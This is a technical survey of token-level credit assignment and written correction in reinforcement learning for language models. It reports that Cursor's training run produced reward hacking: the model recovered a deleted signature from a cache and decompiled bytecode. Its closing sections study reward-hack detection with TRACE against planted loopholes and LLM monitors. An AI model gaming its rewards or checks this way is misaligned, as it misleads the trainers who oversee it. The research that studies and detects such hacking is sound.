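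### When splitting a reward leaves the goal unchanged

Both Attention Based Credit and RED rely on potential-based reward shaping, a theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any number computed from a prefix alone. Each token gets an extra reward equal to the change in potential, $F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over a complete output, these rewards add up to

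$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = \big[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_T)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate potentials cancel and only those of the prompt, $s_1$, and the finished output, $s_{T+1}$, remain. If every finished output has a potential of zero, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. The differences in total reward between answers therefore stay the same, and so does the best policy. This version of the proof assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With discounting, the formula for $F_t$ has to include the discount.

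RED meets these conditions. If $\Phi$ is the reward model's score for an unfinished prefix and zero for a finished output, adding $F_t$ to the original reward gives exactly RED's token rewards. The sentence rewards for toxicity that Wu and colleagues tested have the same structure. In the table below, the final score of 0.8 comes from the Mickey Mouse example and the other scores are invented.

| Text added | Score afterwards | Reward | Reward from here to the end |
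|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.1 | | |
| Yes, | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.7 |
| Walter Elias Disney was indeed | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| the original creator of Mickey Mouse. | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

Reinforcement learning credits each token with its own reward plus all later rewards, and this total is listed in the last column. Each total equals the final score minus the score of the prefix before that text. Subtracting the prefix's score doesn't change the average update, so RED can make updates less noisy but doesn't give "Yes" more credit on average than the final score would. In practice, PPO also relies on its critic's predictions, and RED may help by compensating for a poor critic.

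Chan and colleagues prove that Attention Based Credit is a form of reward shaping in which the potential is the final score multiplied by the total attention on the tokens so far. However, the score and the attention weights both come from the finished text, so a prefix's potential depends on how the text ends. The proof therefore holds only if the prefix determines the ending, as when a model always picks its most likely token. It does not cover training, where the model samples tokens at random.

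The best policy is still unchanged, because the token rewards always add up to $R$. But PPO's updates no longer follow that objective exactly. When PPO updates a token, it ignores rewards at earlier tokens because a token normally can't affect them, but with Attention Based Credit it can. Suppose the last word of an answer decides whether the score is 0 or 1, and 90% of the attention is on earlier words. The last word then gets a credit of only 0.1, even though it changes the score by 1.

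Segment rewards change the objective, because the reward model learns from the average of an answer's segment scores but PPO maximises their sum. Two segments scoring 1.0 each have a higher average than five scoring 0.6 each, but a lower sum (2 against 3). Yin and colleagues subtract the typical score for a segment's position in the answer, which reduces the incentive to write more segments but doesn't always remove it.

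The theorem also implies that RED keeps the reward model's faults. If the reward model overrates a word such as "goblin", the best policy under RED still overuses it. Chan and colleagues warn that making a reward easier to optimise could increase overfitting to the reward model, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

### What a weight can change

When a program checks whether answers are right, there is no reward model to take signals from. Methods for this setting usually multiply GRPO's advantage by a weight for each token:

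$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i.$$

The effect of weighting tokens depends on what determines the weight. Some methods use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy depends only on the prefix, so it scales the positive and negative updates at a position equally, and a phrase that doesn't affect the result still gets an average update of zero. Entropy weighting changes how much training each position gets, but not which token the update favours.

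A weight that also depends on the chosen token or on how the output ends can upset this balance. The average update for a useless token may then be positive or negative, so the method no longer trains for the original reward alone.

### Less credit for unlikely tokens

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, want to stop training from reinforcing errors in outputs that reach the correct answer. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to find a distance in a triangle. It began with an unnecessary table, then wrote some stray Korean, the word "Daisy" and "You're absolutely right" before giving the correct answer. This output was the only correct one in a group of eight, so its advantage was 2.65, and GRPO gave "Daisy" the same credit as the useful steps.

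To see how common this is, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 mark errors in positively rewarded outputs from Qwen3-1.7B during its first 50 GRPO updates. The marked spans contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. GRPO therefore keeps rewarding errors, but the count doesn't show that it makes them more common, because it leaves out similar errors in failed outputs, which get negative credit.

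Their method, TACO, doesn't need error labels. It treats a token as suspicious if the model considered it much less likely than its usual choices in that context. The tail-risk score of token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[\log \frac{\alpha\,\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\right],$$

where $v$ is a token drawn from the model's own probabilities and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The expected log-probability of $v$ is minus the entropy $H$, so the score is positive when the chosen token's probability $p$ is below $\tau = \alpha e^{-H}$. If the output has a positive advantage, TACO multiplies the token's credit by

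$$w_t = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda\,(1 - e^{-r_t}) & \text{if } r_t > 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$. Because $e^{-r_t}$ equals $p/\tau$, the weight falls in a straight line from 1 at the threshold towards 0.1 as the probability approaches zero. The table shows the weight for a token with a probability of 0.001.

| Model's state | Entropy | Threshold $\tau$ | Weight |
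|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 0.0014 | 0.77 |
| Very uncertain | 3 | 0.0005 | 1 |

An unlikely token thus loses most of its credit where the model was confident, and keeps it where many continuations were plausible.

TACO scales down positive credit for unlikely tokens but leaves negative credit unchanged, so it penalises these tokens for being unlikely, which changes the objective. Suppose half of the outputs from some point succeed, with advantages of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and a token with a weight of 0.2 has no effect on success. The token gets +0.2 when the output succeeds and −1 when it fails, or −0.4 on average. Lou and colleagues keep every weight above zero so that the model can still learn useful rare tokens. But a token with a weight of 0.2 becomes more likely only if outputs containing it succeed more than 83% of the time,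 so training would discourage a token that raised the success rate from 50% to 80%.

This penalty could stop a new verbal tic before it spreads, but it would do little about an established one, because a phrase the model often writes is no longer unlikely.

### The evidence for TACO

Lou and colleagues first tested the effect of shared credit in an artificial task. Each attempt was a series of independent steps, each with 100,000 possible actions. A few actions earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned nothing. Giving every step the advantage of the whole attempt worked worse than giving each step credit for its own reward. The gap grew with longer attempts, fewer good actions and smaller groups.

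Both versions had the same objective, so the experiment measures the effect of credit noise and confirms that it slows learning. The better version received the true reward of each step, so the experiment doesn't test TACO's assumption that unlikely tokens are bad.

The researchers then compared TACO with GRPO on eight maths and science tests. TACO raised the average score by 3.20 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 3.24 on Qwen3-4B, and by 2.21 and 2.63 points on two 7-billion-parameter models. It beat the best competing method by 1.4 to 2.2 points on the three models where the researchers tested other methods. When they doubled the length of training, GRPO's accuracy on a competition test levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

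They also varied the rule for reducing positive credit on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reduction (GRPO) | 28.6 |
| TACO | 31.7 |
| TACO's tokens, with their positive credit set to zero | 29.1 |
| Probability alone | 29.8 |
| Entropy alone | 28.5 |
| Random tokens, reduced as often and as strongly | 27.0 |

Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens did worse than GRPO, so the choice of tokens matters. TACO reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of tokens in positively rewarded outputs on average, so a few unlikely tokens seem to have a large effect on training. This is good evidence that TACO makes training more effective, but a token can destabilise training without being an error.

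### Comparing correct and incorrect outputs

Other methods give more weight to tokens that distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. *DelTA* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) starts from each token's gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that token more likely. An ordinary update adds the gradients from correct outputs and subtracts those from incorrect ones. Formatting tokens and names from the problem are common in both groups, so they can dominate each group's average gradient and obscure the tokens that differ. DelTA gives a token more weight if its gradient is closer to its own group's average than to the other's, with weights between 0.8 and 1.2.

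Shared tokens don't necessarily bias the update, because subtracting one side from the other cancels what the two sides have in common. In a small group, the part that doesn't cancel is mostly noise. DelTA may reduce that noise, but its weights depend on both the token and the outcome, so they may change the objective.

On seven maths competitions, DelTA beat the best competing method by 3.26 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.62 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Training only on the half of the tokens that DelTA ranked highest worked better than training on all of them. Training on a random half worked about as well as training on all tokens, and training on the lowest-ranked half quickly collapsed.

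*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) weights tokens by comparing the model's internal features across answers. It gets these features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the model's activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. SAEPO scores each token by how closely its features match those in other correct answers to the same question, minus how closely they match those in incorrect answers. It then adds this score to the advantage, so a token's credit can change sign. The model's average score rose by up to 6.63% on maths and 5.57% on code.

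This signal measures what correlates with success, not what causes it. SAEPO could therefore reward a phrase like "which completes the proof", even though GRPO would not reward it on average.

*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations directly. Its method, SHEAR, measures how far the activations of each span of text are from those of the most similar span in the opposite group (correct or incorrect). The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. SHEAR gives the advantage a larger weight when this distance is larger.

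They compared this distance with success rates estimated by sampling 16 continuations from each point. When averaged by position in the output, distance rose as the success rate fell, with a correlation of −0.96. But two quantities that both change steadily through an output will correlate strongly even if neither locates the important step. For changes between neighbouring points in the same output, the correlation was only −0.42. Noise in the success rates may have weakened this correlation, since the difference between two estimates has a standard error of up to 0.18 and the researchers included changes as small as 0.06.

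In an incorrect output, SHEAR puts more blame on places where success became less likely, as intended. If the same relationship holds within correct outputs, SHEAR also gives more positive credit to steps that made success less likely.

### Masking part of the reasoning

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace a calculation or sentence in the model's reasoning with placeholder tokens and measure how much the probability of the final answer falls. Spans whose replacement causes the largest drops get up to four times the normal weight, and the least important get half. Each output needs at most ten such tests, and the model doesn't have to generate any new text. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* likewise redistributes the advantage according to each token's influence on the model's answer.

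Accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three runs, was as follows. The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Equal weights | Masking | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.1 points are small, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. But inverting the weights lowered accuracy on every model, which suggests that the signal contains useful information. Each training step took 32–74% longer, though the method reached the baseline's final accuracy in less than half the steps.

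Khandoga and colleagues also found harmful text by masking. For 3.5% of the 13,737 spans they analysed, hiding the span made the answer more likely. Training still reinforces these spans when the output is correct, because their weight stays positive.

Hiding a span doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never written it. The model might have made the same calculation a sentence later, so masking can overstate a span's importance. Masking can also understate a span's importance if later text repeats the result. Like exact credit, masking treats a false statement as important if it leads to the right answer, as the one in the face-mask problem does.

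### Proxies for contribution

None of these signals directly measures a token's contribution to the reward. An unlikely token may be an error or a new idea, and high entropy shows only that the model had several plausible options. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the signed change in each token's log-probability distinguishes a trained model's outputs from the original model's, while entropy does not.

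The evidence on entropy is also mixed. *ASTERISM* (2026) notes that updating only high-entropy tokens can match or beat updating all of them. This approach raised average scores by 1.9 and 1.7 points on two models in the DelTA experiments, but by only 0.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B in the TACO experiments.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, try to estimate each token's contribution more closely. They give a token more weight if GRPO's update points in a similar direction to the one that would increase a reward model's score. Their method beat GRPO in all four settings they tested, but it depends on the accuracy of the reward model's gradients.

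He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested another popular signal, the change in a token's probability when the model is told the outcome. They recomputed the probability of each token in 400 reasoning outputs under two prompts. One said the solution was correct and praised it lavishly, and the other said it was wrong and criticised it harshly. If the changes showed which tokens helped, the two prompts should have moved the probabilities in opposite directions.

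Only 8–10% of tokens changed noticeably under both prompts, and 91.4–95.8% of those changed in the same direction. Words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But" changed most, while numbers and mathematical symbols barely changed. The signal therefore mostly reflects how easily a comment on the solution changes the wording.

The researchers then trained a model to follow the direction of these changes, this time with the correct answer as the extra information. For the tokens that changed most, they replaced the sign of GRPO's advantage with the sign of the change. This reversed the sign for only 1.5–5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates. The reward fell from about 0.8 to zero, and the model repeated words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

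Their own method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation, ignores the direction of the changes. It reduces credit for the most sensitive tokens by up to 20%, then rescales the weights so that they average one. It beat GRPO by an average of 4.7 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points on Qwen3-4B across five maths competitions. Reducing the credit by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse. He and colleagues suggest that these tokens, although easy to replace, help keep long reasoning coherent.

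Increasing the credit of the same tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less than reducing it did. If sensitivity measured how much credit a token deserved, one of these changes should have made training worse. The random controls for TACO, DelTA and masking show that uneven weighting alone doesn't explain the improvements. But a signal can improve accuracy without identifying which tokens caused the result.

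## The case for written correction at the faulty point

A score or weight makes a token more or less likely, but it doesn't specify a better alternative. Supporters of written correction describe the fault in words, then train the model towards what it would have written had it seen that description. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) notes that a critique often turns a wrong first attempt into a right second one. In those cases the model can already do better with a critique, and training only has to teach it to do so without one.

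Written correction can also target habits that barely affect the final reward. Even exact credit assignment would barely discourage such a habit, but a trainer who objects to it can say so in writing.

### A hint at one turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company, which makes an AI code editor, trained the coding model it released in May 2026. In its main example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on with valid calls. One mistake among hundreds of calls hardly changes the final reward. Cursor corrects it in four steps:

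1. Choose the turn where the model could have done better and write a short hint, in this case a reminder listing the available tools.
2. Insert the hint into the context at that turn and compute the probabilities that the model now gives to each token. The model with the hint is the teacher.
3. Compute the probabilities that the model gives without the hint. The model without the hint is the student.
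4. Update the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This update covers only the chosen turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole output.

This is self-distillation, because the teacher and the student are the same model with different information. Suppose the model is about to name a tool, with these invented probabilities:

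| Tool | Without hint ($p$) | With hint ($q$) | $\log(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| Best valid tool | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| Other valid tools | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 |

The divergence $\sum p \log(p/q)$ is 1.16, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training therefore moves probability from the missing tool to the valid ones.

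Suppose the agent finishes its task 70% of the time after a valid call and 69% after a call to the missing tool. Exact credit for the bad call would be −0.004, while the whole-output reward has a standard deviation of 0.46, more than a hundred times as large. The hint's effect on training depends only on how much the teacher's and student's predictions differ, so it is strong even though the mistake lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. The hint therefore adds a new goal to training instead of giving a more precise estimate of the old reward.

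Cursor used hints on many behaviours, from coding style to communication, but published no ablation (an otherwise identical run without the hints), so nobody outside the company can tell how much the hints contributed. The same training run also produced reward hacking. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover Python cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor attributes the hacks to its large-scale creation of synthetic tasks. It found them with monitoring agents, and hints can correct a fault only after a person or a critic has noticed it.

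### Turning the disagreement into credit

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply the same idea to every token of an output. They show that the gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, with the advantage

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

for each possible token $v$ at position $t$, where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the output so far. This is the last column of the table above.

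In one example, a user asks a model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback on its answer is "Don't include n." When the model rescores the answer with this feedback in context, the new scores differ from the original ones mainly where the code sets the end of the range. Rescoring generates no new text, so it adds little computation.

With error messages and failed tests as feedback, this method reached 48.8% accuracy on recent competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The teacher also received a correct solution when the model's own attempts included one. Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the advantages within each output, so that every token in it had the same advantage. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. Part of the gain therefore comes from the information in the feedback and doesn't depend on finer credit.

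They acknowledge that these advantages are biased estimates of the effect on expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that the usual token-by-token version can settle on a worse policy, because it ignores how an early choice leads to disagreement later. An agent's real mistake may come many turns before the turn where a hint changes its predictions.

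*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest public test of Cursor's combination. The test used a language model to simulate three users: a student who disliked AI-sounding homework, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. After each turn, a judge read the user's reply and scored the agent's action. If the reply contained a useful correction, the judge also wrote a hint. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

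| Training signal | 4-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only (GRPO) | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Scores and selected hints | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Scores and random hints | not reported | 16.1 |

Training with hints alone was slow, partly because many replies contained no correction. The experiment used the hints that left the teacher's most likely tokens closest to the student's, and choosing hints at random removed the benefit. It shows that hints can speed up the removal of habits that the scores already penalise. It doesn't test Cursor's harder case, a habit that barely affects the reward.

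### Marking the wrong steps

A critic's comments can also adjust an ordinary reward. In Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), *CAPO*, a general-purpose language model reads a whole solution in one pass and lists the wrong steps. The method keeps only the step numbers and gives token $t$ the reward

$$R_t = 2r - \mathbb{1}(t \text{ is in a wrong step}),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A token in a correct solution gets 2, or 1 if its step is wrong. A token in an incorrect solution gets 0 or −1. The advantage compares each value with the average over all tokens in the group.

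A faulty step in a correct solution can still have a positive advantage. Suppose wrong steps make up 10% of the text in correct solutions and 40% in incorrect ones, and all solutions are equally long. If half the solutions are correct, the average token reward is 0.75, so training still reinforces a faulty step with a reward of 1. If three-quarters are correct, the average is about 1.3, so training discourages the same step. The penalty therefore becomes more effective against faulty steps in correct solutions as the model improves.

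Because one critique may be wrong, Xie and colleagues also sampled four critiques and combined them by vote. An intersection vote penalises a step only if all four critiques mark it as faulty, while a majority vote penalises it if at least half do. The table shows average accuracy across maths and general reasoning tests.

| Model | GRPO | One critique | Intersection | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
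| Llama 3 1B | 15.9 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.3 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 28.6 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.5 | 36.8 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

Both voting schemes beat GRPO on every model, while a single critique helped on only two. The critics had 70 or 72 billion parameters, so the smaller models were learning from a much more capable one. Using a language model to judge only the outcome gave no such gain. However, the step critic supplied new information as well as finer credit, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The tests also measured final answers, not whether the reasoning became sounder.

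In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's average score from 29.4 to 27.4. Xie and colleagues found that when the penalty is too strong, the model writes long series of simple, correct steps, so its reward per token rises while its accuracy falls.

### When the critique and the reward disagree

A good output can contain a fault, so a local critique may discourage something that the whole-output reward reinforces. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used the reward to set the direction of each update and the critique to set its strength. They trained a 124-billion-parameter model to write interactive web applications. A critic checked each application against a list of requirements, gave it a graded score and traced each failure to the code that probably caused it.

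If an application scored below its group's average, the faulty code got three times the normal weight, related code 1.5 times and everything else the normal weight. If it scored above average, all the diagnosed code kept its normal weight and the rest got 1.2 times. The model's pass rates on a benchmark of such applications, averaged over eight evaluation runs, were:

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
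| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, diagnosed faults always penalised | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, weights that follow its direction | 41.25% |

Grading the reward added 6 points without making credit assignment any finer, and the local weights added another 8.25. The weights also made many updates larger. The ablation has no control that puts the weights on randomly chosen code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the diagnoses.

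Jin and colleagues argue that always penalising faults works less well because it can override the comparison between outputs. But their weights also penalise flagged code on average, as TACO's weights penalise unlikely tokens. Code that appears equally often in outputs with advantages of +1 and −1 gets an average credit of (1 − 3)/2 = −1 if the critic flags it and (1.2 − 1)/2 = +0.1 if not.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) met a similar conflict in *HindSearch*, where they trained an agent to answer questions by searching. When they added the hint's log ratio to GRPO's advantage, every run collapsed within 25 to 85 steps. The two signals often had opposite signs on the same token, so their sum served neither purpose. Training was stable when they kept the hint as a separate loss.

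### What a hint needs to work

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) divides self-distillation into four steps, any of which can fail. The teacher must use the extra information, its predictions must be useful, the student must learn from them, and the new behaviour must appear without the extra information.

Written correction depends on a critic that can correctly diagnose the fault. In *HindSearch*, a 27-billion-parameter judge was given each failed search and the correct answer, then described what the agent should have done. The agent's average score was 39.4%, compared with 33.6% for the best earlier method. The agent scored only 34.7% when the judge was not given the correct answer, and 34.8% when a 7-billion-parameter judge was given it.

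Placing the hint precisely did not help in that experiment. The best version attached the same critique to every search in the failed attempt. The score was 35.5% when the judge instead put a hint only at the earliest critical search. Liu and colleagues suggest that many critiques concern the whole search and fit badly at one point. A poor plan, for example, has no obvious location, unlike a call to a missing tool. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) adds that locating an error can take explicit reasoning, which a teacher that only rescores existing tokens doesn't do.

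Even an accurate hint can lead training to change the wrong tokens. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with two kinds of hint. When the teacher was given a reference solution, it lowered the probability of almost every token, even in correct solutions, because the reference used different wording and notation. The second kind of hint was a critique that copied the model's correct steps and rewrote only the faulty one, and it concentrated the teacher's disagreement with the model at the error. The model's accuracy was 35.8% with critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy used the same test to pick each method's best checkpoint, so the gap between the two hints is uncertain.

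Small differences in the critique's form also mattered. If the critique quoted the faulty step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the fault. If it marked a step as correct without repeating it, the teacher switched to other wording and penalised the step.

Self-distillation can even create spurious behaviours. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, found that filler such as "To solve this problem efficiently" got as much credit as the choice of algorithm. In their interpretation, a token gets credit for making the feedback more predictable, whether or not it helps solve the problem. They reduce the credit for filler by rescoring the output with an unrelated question and subtracting part of that score, which penalises text that would fit any question. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026)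 reports that students trained by a teacher with solutions in its context wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when their own context contained only the question.

The student must also be able to act on what it learns. A reminder of the available tools is useful if the agent's ordinary context already lists them, because the model can learn to consult the list. A hint that reveals an answer doesn't teach the model to use information it already has. In one *HindSearch* example, the agent had to find the director of the film *Brazil*, and the critique suggested searching for "Terry Gilliam Brazil 1985", which contains the answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under a common form of the loss, the student can do no better than match the teacher's predictions averaged over the information the student can't see, which can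 leave the student more uncertain. One remedy, described in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), is to show the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of a single solution.

Weak models may fail to use the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, though its advantage grew with model size in the Qwen3 family.

### The critic's preferences enter the objective

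A short calculation shows how far a hint can override the reward. Suppose the model faces one choice, and option $a$ has expected reward $Q_a$ and probability $q_a$ under a fixed teacher. If training maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence used above, the best probabilities are

$$p_a = \frac{q_a\, e^{Q_a/\lambda}}{\sum_b q_b\, e^{Q_b/\lambda}}.$$

If every option earns the same reward, the exponentials cancel and $p_a = q_a$. So when a habit doesn't affect the reward, the hint alone determines how often the model keeps it.

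A habit that the reward favours is harder to remove. Suppose a hint against goblins reduces mentions of them to 5% of the teacher's answers, but the reward still gives answers that mention them a bonus of 0.1. The best policy then mentions goblins 13% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 89% of the time with $\lambda = 0.02$. The hint can counteract a misspecified reward only if trainers give it enough weight, and increasing that weight also strengthens the effect of any mistaken preference the critic has.

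The teacher may also change in ways no one requested. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that models given richer hints express less uncertainty, and warns that students may lose useful doubt along with needless words. Hübotter and colleagues, by contrast, present shorter reasoning as a benefit. On one chemistry question, their model used 764 tokens and answered correctly, while the GRPO model used 5,549, wrote "Wait" 25 times and answered incorrectly. The same pressure towards confidence could reduce accuracy on problems where the model needs to check its work.

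Sometimes the critic's criteria include features that others would call padding. In *OpenClaw-RL*, the simulated teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens, and the simulated teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!" Training counted as successful when the model produced these features.

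## The case that the reward's content matters more than its resolution

Critics of finer credit assignment make two independent arguments. The first is that a misspecified reward stays misspecified however precisely training distributes it. The second is that whole-output rewards may already contain enough information to train each step, so finer credit would add little even when the reward is right.

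### A bad reward, precisely assigned

Suppose the trainers want to maximise $R$, but the scorer also pays a bonus $b$ for any output that contains a creature word. Exact credit is a change in expected reward, so the bonus simply adds a second change:

$$\hat{A}(s_t, y_t) = A(s_t, y_t) + b\,\big[g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_t)\big].$$

Here $g(s)$ is the probability that the finished output will contain a creature word, given the text so far. The table tracks one answer, using a bonus of 0.1 and invented probabilities.

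| Text added | Chance of a creature word | Exact credit from the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 5% | |
| Your program has a memory leak. | 5% | 0 |
| Picture a small | 40% | +0.035 |
| goblin | 100% | +0.060 |
| that never returns what it borrows. | 100% | 0 |

A whole-output reward would give every token in this answer the same +0.095 from the bonus. Exact credit gives 63% of the bonus to a single word and none to the explanation of the memory leak. It also reinforces "Picture a small", because those words make a mention of a goblin more likely.

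If OpenAI's scorer rewarded creature words themselves, exact credit assignment would have taught the model to use them more efficiently. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, which changed what the model learned from without changing how credit was assigned.

Misspecified rewards are common even in good reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with new biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in a particular order. A simple correction inside the reward model reduced some of these biases with little labelled data, but not others.

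Fixing the content of a reward is also difficult. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias redirects training pressure towards others. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more might do so by flattering the user.

This argument doesn't apply to methods that change what is judged. A process reward model (PRM) that gives low scores to irrelevant metaphors, or a written hint against them, adds a preference that the original reward lacked. But better content doesn't require finer resolution. Yu and colleagues made reasoning more useful by adding a term to a whole-output reward. More generally, trainers can add up a judge's step scores and deliver the total at the end. On average, this produces the same update as giving each step its own score plus all later ones, although individual updates are noisier.

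### Token credit as an audit tool

Supporters of finer credit can reply that credit concentrated on "goblin" might also reveal the problem. An auditor could average the credit for each word over thousands of outputs and look for words that receive more than they should. OpenAI instead had to suspect the words first. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check for verbal tics. OpenAI later compared the scores of whole outputs with and without them.

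No one seems to have shown that token credit can expose a preference that the trainers neither intended nor planted, though several methods come close. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, calculate how much each token contributes to a reward model's score. They define a token's influence as the change in score when a meaningless padding token replaces it:

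$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_{\varnothing}).$$

$E$ is the list of vectors that represent the tokens, $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for the padding token. The approximation takes one forward and one backward pass through the reward model to estimate the influence of every token in a step. An auditor could use it to search for overrated words, but Wu and colleagues used it only for training.

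Their training method could concentrate a misspecified reward on the most influential tokens. Each token gets the PRM's score for its step, plus up to half that score in proportion to the size of the token's influence. If a 50-token step scores 1 and "goblin" accounts for 40% of the total influence, "goblin" gets 1.2, while a typical other token gets about 1.006.

The method also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, because using the sign worked less well. The most influential token in a bad step would therefore get the heaviest penalty even if it had raised the step's score.

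With this method, models reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the training steps. The process reward model supplied extra information, so finer credit explains only part of the speedup. A method that teaches the intended skill this much faster will probably also teach an unintended preference faster, leaving trainers less time to notice it.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) revealed unintended preferences at the level of single tokens. Ten open reward models scored every possible one-token response to questions about values. They overrated common words and could be biased against certain identity groups. But each token was a complete response, so the results don't show whether assigning credit within a long answer would expose the same preferences.

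In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the closest demonstration with longer outputs, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted several loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. In another, the checker passed any program that contained the keyword "else", which is much like a bonus for the word "goblin".

TRACE cuts a model's reasoning short at successive points, forces an answer and measures the average reward at each cut. The resulting curve resembles the success-rate curve that resampling produces, except that the model has to answer at once. A model that exploits a loophole can usually earn the reward after very little reasoning, so TRACE flags outputs whose average reward across the cuts is higher than the untrained model's.

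Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitoring by large language models, which read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They measured detection by F1, which falls with both missed hacks and false alarms. When a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to exploit hints in its prompts, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on maths and the monitor about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. Grouping outputs by their TRACE scores and comparing the text in each group also identified the planted loopholes.

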